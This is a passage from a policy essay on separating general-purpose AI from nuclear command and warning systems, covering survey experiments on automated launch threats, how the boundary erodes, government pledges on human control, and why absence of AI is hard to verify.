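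But leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, so if both governments are convinced that AI in the core is decisive, they will play the first game even if the advantage is imaginary. Officials who ask for integration should therefore have to test it against a version of the system without AI and show what it would let the country do in a war, rather than just point to a rival's programme.

### Whether a machine makes a threat more believable

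Automating a launch might also bring an advantage by making threats more credible. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal, but a machine programmed to fire would do so anyway. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which one driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

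Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In one form of the threat, Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected an attack Putin had warned against, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

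The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Automation raised the average estimate by about a further 12 percentage points and increased the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9% to 20%. Participants also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with the automated system.

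The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy the automated and non-automated threats was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions:

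| Members of Parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human decision | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians didn't find the automated threat significantly more credible, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

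This is modest evidence that automation could work as a threat. The effect on politicians was small, and answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. In the story, everyone knew that the system was on, while a real government would wonder whether the threat was a bluff and the system could secretly be switched off. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them, since they made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of disarmament.

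A general-purpose model would add nothing to such a threat, because a simple circuit can remove a leader's ability to back down just as well. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry that a ban on automated launch would fail than that separation from general-purpose AI would. A leader who wanted to frighten an opponent might break the ban openly. Schwartz and Horowitz list all of the five major nuclear powers except Russia as having made commitments to limit AI in nuclear command.

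### How the boundary moves without a decision

Most changes to the core will be less dramatic. Suppose a warning centre uses old recordings to test a model that summarises sensor reports. The model works well, so the centre runs it beside the live displays, where officers can compare its summaries with their own. The officers come to like it, and the next budget assumes that the centre needs fewer analysts. After that, the centre can't switch off the model without hiring more people. Officials approved each step, but nobody decided that nuclear warning should depend on a general-purpose model.

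A centre can lose the ability to work without the model just as quietly, because the fallback will still be in the manual when hardly anyone can use it. If a centre has 20 analysts who can work without the model, a quarter of them leave each year, and their replacements train only with it, about eight will remain after three years and five after five years.

Modernisation can remove safeguards that nobody had written down. When an old system requires an officer to read a number from one screen and type it into another, the officer has a chance to notice that the number is absurd. A designer who sees this step as a waste of time may remove it. The Arms Control Association wants Congress and the executive branch to make sure that new systems reproduce the human checks in the old ones and leave out unnecessary software functions. Hays makes a similar point about permissive action links, whose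 designers slowed the process so that people could intervene.

Missile defence may put the most pressure on the boundary. Golden Dome, President Trump's programme to defend the whole United States against missiles, is meant to include interceptors in space that could hit a missile while its engine is still burning. By Blair's timetable, the engine burns for four to seven minutes and a satellite detects it after about one, which leaves three to six minutes for an interceptor to launch and reach its target. Warning officers don't give their first judgment until minute four, and the president hears about the threat after that. The defence would have to act before the president knew of an attack, which is a strong reason to automate it.

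That may be acceptable for missile defence, because an interceptor fired at a false alarm does far less harm than a nuclear missile. But the defence would use some of the same satellites as nuclear warning. If its software misclassified a harmless event as a launch and fired interceptors, warning officers might take the firing as confirmation of an attack, even though the firing and their own warning relied on the same data. An adversary might also see the interceptors rising and wonder what they were.

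Hays expects future missile defences to use AI to combine data from many American and allied sensors and to hand over tracking of a missile from one sensor to another. If this works, missile-defence crews will have a clearer picture than the nuclear warning officers, who will naturally ask to see it. Refusing would seem unreasonable, especially during an alarm. But once the officers rely on it, the AI is part of nuclear warning, even though a missile-defence programme paid for it. It would be safer to show them the combined picture on a separate screen, labelled as AI output, and keep the original sensor data on the main one.

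### Safeguards that gave way, and some that held

Armed forces have weakened nuclear safeguards for speed before. From about 1960, the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air day and night so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them on the ground. Several crashed. In 1968, one carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium. The flights then stopped. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that by that time radars could give 15 minutes or more of warning, so bombers no longer had to be in the air to escape.

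Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, so that an attack on Washington couldn't prevent retaliation. This weakened civilian control, and the government cut back the practice at the end of the Cold War. The eight zeros on the Minuteman panels were harder to defend, because they made a lock almost useless for the sake of convenience.

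A similar tradeoff still exists in regional missile warning. According to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, American doctrine for warning forces in a region allows some false warnings in exchange for more time to alert them. That is sensible if a false warning only sends soldiers to a shelter, but it would be dangerous if the same standard came to apply to warnings that reach the president, for example because both used the same software.

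Somebody chose each of these, so none quite matches the gradual erosion described above. The closest case is the one Butler described, in which the country could wait out an attack under official policy, but its procedures came to be based on the assumption that it wouldn't.

Some safeguards have held. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off daily alert, and more than twenty years later Brown and Lewis found that they were still off alert. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers checked the sensor stations before going further, even though their screens showed an attack. In January 1995 Russia reportedly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the case used to order a nuclear strike, but he didn't use it.

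The bomber decision probably lasted because it came from the president, was easy to check and left other weapons on alert. The airborne patrols ended after a disaster had made the danger obvious and radars offered another way to gain time. Separation from AI lacks some of these advantages. It is harder to check, because a warning display looks much the same whether or not a model has shaped the data, while a bomber without its bombs looks different from one ready to fly. The physical parts of the separation, such as a missing cable or a switch that can only be turned by hand, are therefore the most likely to survive.

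### Signs that separation is giving way

Some signs would be visible to the public, while others would appear only in classified records.

| Sign | Why it matters | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stop promising a human "in the loop" and promise one "on the loop" | A person who only supervises may no longer have to act before the system does | The public |
| Requests for AI in the core cite a rival's programme but no test results | Fear is replacing evidence of an advantage | Congress |
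| Budgets cut warning or translation staff because of a new tool | The fallback is losing its people | Congress |
| Missile defence and nuclear warning begin to share software that combines sensor data | AI bought for one may reach the other | Auditors |
| A trial passes its end date and live crews still use the tool | The trial has become normal operation | Inspectors |
| New deadlines assume that the AI is working | Crews can no longer do the job without it | Inspectors |
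| Emergency connections stay open after a crisis | A temporary exception has become permanent | Inspectors |

The first sign is already faintly visible. At the 2025 conference where Neuman spoke, officers promised a human in the loop in the remarks TWZ quoted directly, but TWZ also summarised officers there as saying that humans would need to be "in or at least on the loop".

In exercises, the most useful figure to track is how long the president, or the person playing that role, has to decide. If AI shortens the staff's work from ten minutes to seven and the president's time rises from seven minutes to ten, the tool is doing what its supporters promised. If the president still has seven minutes, the three minutes saved have gone to something else, perhaps more briefing or an earlier launch. The government would then be accepting the risks of AI near the core without getting the main benefit.

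## Agreeing on separation with other states and checking it

A country that keeps general-purpose AI out of its own strategic core could still suffer from a false alarm in another country's, so it has good reason to want other nuclear-armed states to do the same. None has publicly promised to. Their statements so far are about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and a government can maintain that control while using general-purpose models in much of its warning and planning.

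### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in a joint 2022 working paper. They committed to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted by Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. The United States put the same words in its first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI, then dropped them when it sought other countries' support. According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, officials from countries without nuclear weapons had worried that the promise might make it seem legitimate for a human to use nuclear weapons.

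On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than an agreement on separation because it does not cover the information on which that decision is based.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which isn't legally binding. Member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". They also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that autonomously initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

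The General Assembly vote on the nuclear resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. In committee a month earlier, 52 countries had opposed the nuclear text or abstained, compared with 10 for a broader resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Four of the governments that withheld support had already made the promises quoted in the resolution's preamble. Presumably they objected less to human control than to the General Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear forces.

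The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but public reports leave it unclear whether members have voted on a new text. Two other votes from the same session are easy to mistake for such a vote. 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and a committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft on AI governance that leaves out military uses, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control of these weapons because of AI, at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

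Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to Voice of America (November 2026), none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Until one side publishes a text, the agreement is weaker than the Biden-Xi statement, which at least mentioned nuclear weapons.

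### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia was slow to take a position. In December 2024 the commander of its missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI for some routine tasks was not fully worked out. He did not rule out doing so later. In October 2025 Su and colleagues still found no clear official stance. But in May 2026, in a report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Russia said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons and called this approach "an immutable constant".

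Russia is less willing to discuss details. In the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has rejected debate about the forms and degrees of human involvement, and it has said it is too early to discuss rules for AI. In November 2026 Russia and the United States blocked formal negotiations on a binding treaty about such weapons, according to El Imparcial's *La ONU negocia a contrarreloj en Ginebra* (2026).

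India has no clear official position on AI in nuclear command, though retired Indian officers have argued against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. India has said that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorize nuclear use, with advice from a separate executive council. Pakistan has also mostly discussed military AI without mentioning nuclear weapons. The exception is its support for the document from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, which affirmed human control where AI is involved in nuclear command. Neither country belongs to the NPT, so neither took part in the process in which Russia and the United States made their 2026 statements.

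### Human control and separation

The table compares what each promise asks people to control with the AI it would still allow.

| Promise | What people must control | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and carrying out the decision | A model that drafts the warning summary, if an officer approves it |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision | Models in every step before and after it |
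| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Models anywhere, under human oversight |
| Russia, 2026 | Whatever makes the human role "decisive" | Models in any role that officials consider secondary |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Military decisions made with AI | AI in all of those decisions |

The United States also promised in its own 2026 report for the NPT conference to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Its 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. The change may be only editorial, but someone could read the shorter wording as requiring one person somewhere in the process, whereas the older wording required a person at every critical step.

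In March of the same year, Admiral Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. His statement is consistent with the promise, so the promise is weak evidence of separation.

A separation pledge would have to name the equipment it covers. For example, a government could say that no general-purpose model will handle data between its sensors and its warning displays, or run on any computer that carries a launch order. Finding a single model in any of those places would prove the pledge false. A broken promise of human control is much harder to detect, because the government can almost always point to a person who approved something.

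Even a pledge about equipment could mean different things to different signatories. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term for NC3 refers mainly to software for command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing the forces. If both countries promised to keep language models out of "NC3", China might think its warning radars were exempt.

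### Why absence is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors have usually checked things they could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Both sides understood the physics, and the measurement revealed little else about the missile.

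No similar instrument can detect a language model. A computer running one looks like any other computer. A technician can copy the model onto it or delete it in minutes, so an inspector who finds no model one day learns almost nothing about whether one will be there the next. A missile, by contrast, needs a factory, a crew and a launcher, and it is hard to hide all of them before an inspection.

Inspectors would also have far more to check. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026. If the United States has about 250 NC3 systems and each inspection covered one of them, Russian inspectors would need almost 14 years at that rate to see them all once. If ten of the 250 contained a forbidden model, 18 inspections chosen at random would miss all ten about 47% of the time. That assumes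 nobody removed the models before the inspections, and it leaves out the feeder systems.

Inspection would be dangerous for the host. To show that no AI model sits between a satellite and a warning screen, officials would have to reveal the whole path to a rival, including the places where a fault or an attack would do the most harm. They would also have to let foreign technicians bring test equipment near it. A government might reasonably decide that the inspection was a bigger threat to its core than the other side's AI.

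Participants in the project by Wehsener and colleagues proposed getting around the secrecy problem with zero-knowledge reviews, which use mathematics to prove a statement about a program without revealing the program. A state could prove, for instance, that the software on a warning computer was identical to a version it had registered a year earlier. This would expose a secret change to that program, but it would not cover a second computer in the next room or an analyst who pasted that computer's output into a report.

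Another idea is to track the powerful chips used to train large models. That might reveal a big military AI project, but it wouldn't show where a finished model was running.

Biological weapons offer a discouraging precedent. The convention that bans them came into force in 1975 and still has no formal verification system. As with AI, the technology has civilian uses, many private companies and laboratories have it, and the knowledge is widely available.

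### What partial measures would reveal

States could still learn something about each other from measures that fall well short of inspection.

The easiest measure to adopt is a declared boundary, in which each government publishes a list of the functions it keeps free of general-purpose AI. Su and colleagues propose national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, perhaps with the UN Security Council's endorsement. A declaration would give outsiders something to compare with later evidence. If a government said its warning centres used no language models and its air force then advertised for one to summarise radar reports, journalists and foreign intelligence agencies would notice. Such checks would work better for the United States, which publishes budgets and holds hearings, than for Russia or China. A very detailed declaration would help an attacker, so governments would probably name the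 functions without describing the systems that perform them.

A shared vocabulary would make declarations more useful. The five major nuclear powers have already written a joint glossary of nuclear terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes extending the glossary to AI. An extended glossary could settle, for example, whether "NC3" includes a radar.

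Governments could also exchange test methods without exchanging results. Technical experts who worked with Wehsener and colleagues thought that states could agree on standards for testing AI without giving away sensitive details. If China and the United States swapped instructions for an exercise with every model switched off, each would learn which failures the other worried about and whether the other knew how to look for them. Neither would learn whether the other had run the exercise or passed it, but either could copy a better test from the other without trusting it.

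American officials publicly described permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, in the early 1960s, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks, whether or not it could inspect them.

Demonstrations on non-secret equipment would show a little more. Engineers could build a mock warning centre with a one-way link and a hand-operated switch, then invite foreign specialists to try to get a signal past them. Similarly, from 2007 Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock warhead, so that Norwegian inspectors could test their methods without learning how to build a bomb. A successful demonstration would show that the barrier works and that the host knows how to build it, but the visitors would still have to trust that the real centre had one.

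Hotlines could help after an accident, though they reveal nothing about the core in normal times. Su and colleagues suggest dedicated lines for incidents involving AI, and think India and Pakistan may particularly need one. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit that month.

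After an ordinary accident, a government calling another state can explain that a valve failed and that engineers have replaced it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* warns that a government may be unable to explain why a model failed or guarantee that it won't fail again, so the other side has less reason to believe the caller. A country with a separated core would have a better message, since it could say that the faulty system had no connection to its nuclear forces. That claim would be more convincing if the country had declared the boundary years earlier.

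Launch postures are the easiest of these to observe. Satellites can see whether bombers are standing loaded near a runway and whether mobile missiles have left their garrisons. Inspectors can check whether warheads are in storage or on missiles. None of this would show where AI is running, so it is a poor guide to compliance. But a slower posture leaves less reason to want AI in the core, so it is indirect evidence that the danger is lower. Su and colleagues think that shared worry about launching on AI-generated warnings could be an opening for talks, but they find that states seem to be holding on to launch-on-warning postures more firmly than before.

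### How far the proposals go

Wehsener and colleagues' list is the most flexible. They sort possible measures into four groups: limits on AI in certain weapons and command systems, standards for safe use, shared education and expertise, and better communication in a crisis. Within each group, the options range from a remark by one official to a treaty with many parties. A statement by Shanahan that the United States would not build a dead hand with AI is at the low end, and an agreement on testing standards, with inspections, is at the high end. A government can start wherever its politics allow, but the first steps are so easy that it could stop there and claim progress.

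Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine with a nuclear warhead, as a goal that states could reach soon. They think none is in service yet. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is allegedly in development, which makes the ban both urgent and hard to agree. The ban might also have to cover craft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise claim that its drone was conventional. The researchers consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic and would use existing meetings. They also suggest rules for behaviour, modelled on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set procedures for avoiding dangerous incidents at sea. Navies can observe whether the other side follows such rules, but the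 rules would cover only encounters between forces, not the inside of the core.

The Future of Life Institute's framework came out of three years of meetings among experts from all five major nuclear powers, ending in Geneva in December 2024. It goes further towards separation, proposing an air gap between the launch command and the systems for warning and decision support. If AI helps to detect threats, the framework recommends giving officers another source to compare with the AI's output. It also proposes regular national audits, a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, a meeting of senior military leaders every two years, and eventually an international agency. The framework concedes that transparency about algorithms may be "utopian" among rivals, and that software is harder to verify than missiles because it is invisible.

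In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts met at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, and appealed to governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. In a speech there, Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said that AI that helps with warning should have no physical connection to launch authority and that nobody should use AI to choose nuclear targets. Kimball also urged nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems, and to move away from postures that require a quick launch. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also lists independent audits but does not explain how the auditors would get access.

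A physical break between warning and launch may be the most realistic request, but it doesn't protect the warning itself. None of the four sets of proposals includes a call for states to keep general-purpose AI out of warning altogether.

Diplomacy has moved slowly even on the easier items. UN members held their first general discussion of military AI in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026), and Kimball calls the results inconclusive. The NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. The nuclear-armed states have yet to hold sustained talks about what a human in the loop should do.

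### Separating without an agreement

A government can separate its own core without waiting for an agreement or a way to verify one. The main benefit is fewer errors in that core, which it gets whatever its rivals do. An American president with a more reliable warning system is better off even if Russia's relies heavily on language models. Russia is better off too, since it would be the target of a mistaken American launch. If separation is the best choice regardless of what a rival does, as in one version of the two-state game, verification doesn't strengthen the case for it. Acting alone also avoids long negotiations and foreign inspections.

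AI in the core seems unlikely to give a military advantage in warning and launch, so objecting to separation on those grounds is weak. A better objection is that a rival can't see the restraint. Chinese planners who assume that American warning officers use AI will prepare for fast and possibly mistaken American decisions, and may keep their own missiles ready to fire sooner. The United States would then have fewer false alarms of its own but would still face a nervous opponent. Declarations and demonstrations would help a little, and a visible change in launch posture would help more.

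Policies that one government adopts alone are also easy to reverse. Kimball considers changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate and wants binding agreements. But a treaty that nobody can verify may not last much longer than a national law. Physical separation, with no cable connecting general-purpose AI to the core, could outlast both. Some negotiators would rather keep the option of putting AI in the core as a bargaining chip. That makes sense for a weapon a rival fears, but separation is a safety measure, and a country that delays it bears the risk in the meantime.

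Unilateral restraint is harder to defend outside the core. A country that stopped using AI to look for submarines while its rival carried on would give up a possible military advantage without making its own submarines any safer. Limits on that kind of AI need to be reciprocal, which requires some of the verification that nobody yet knows how to do. Separating the core requires neither reciprocity nor verification, so a government can start there and put its diplomatic effort into the problems it can't solve alone.
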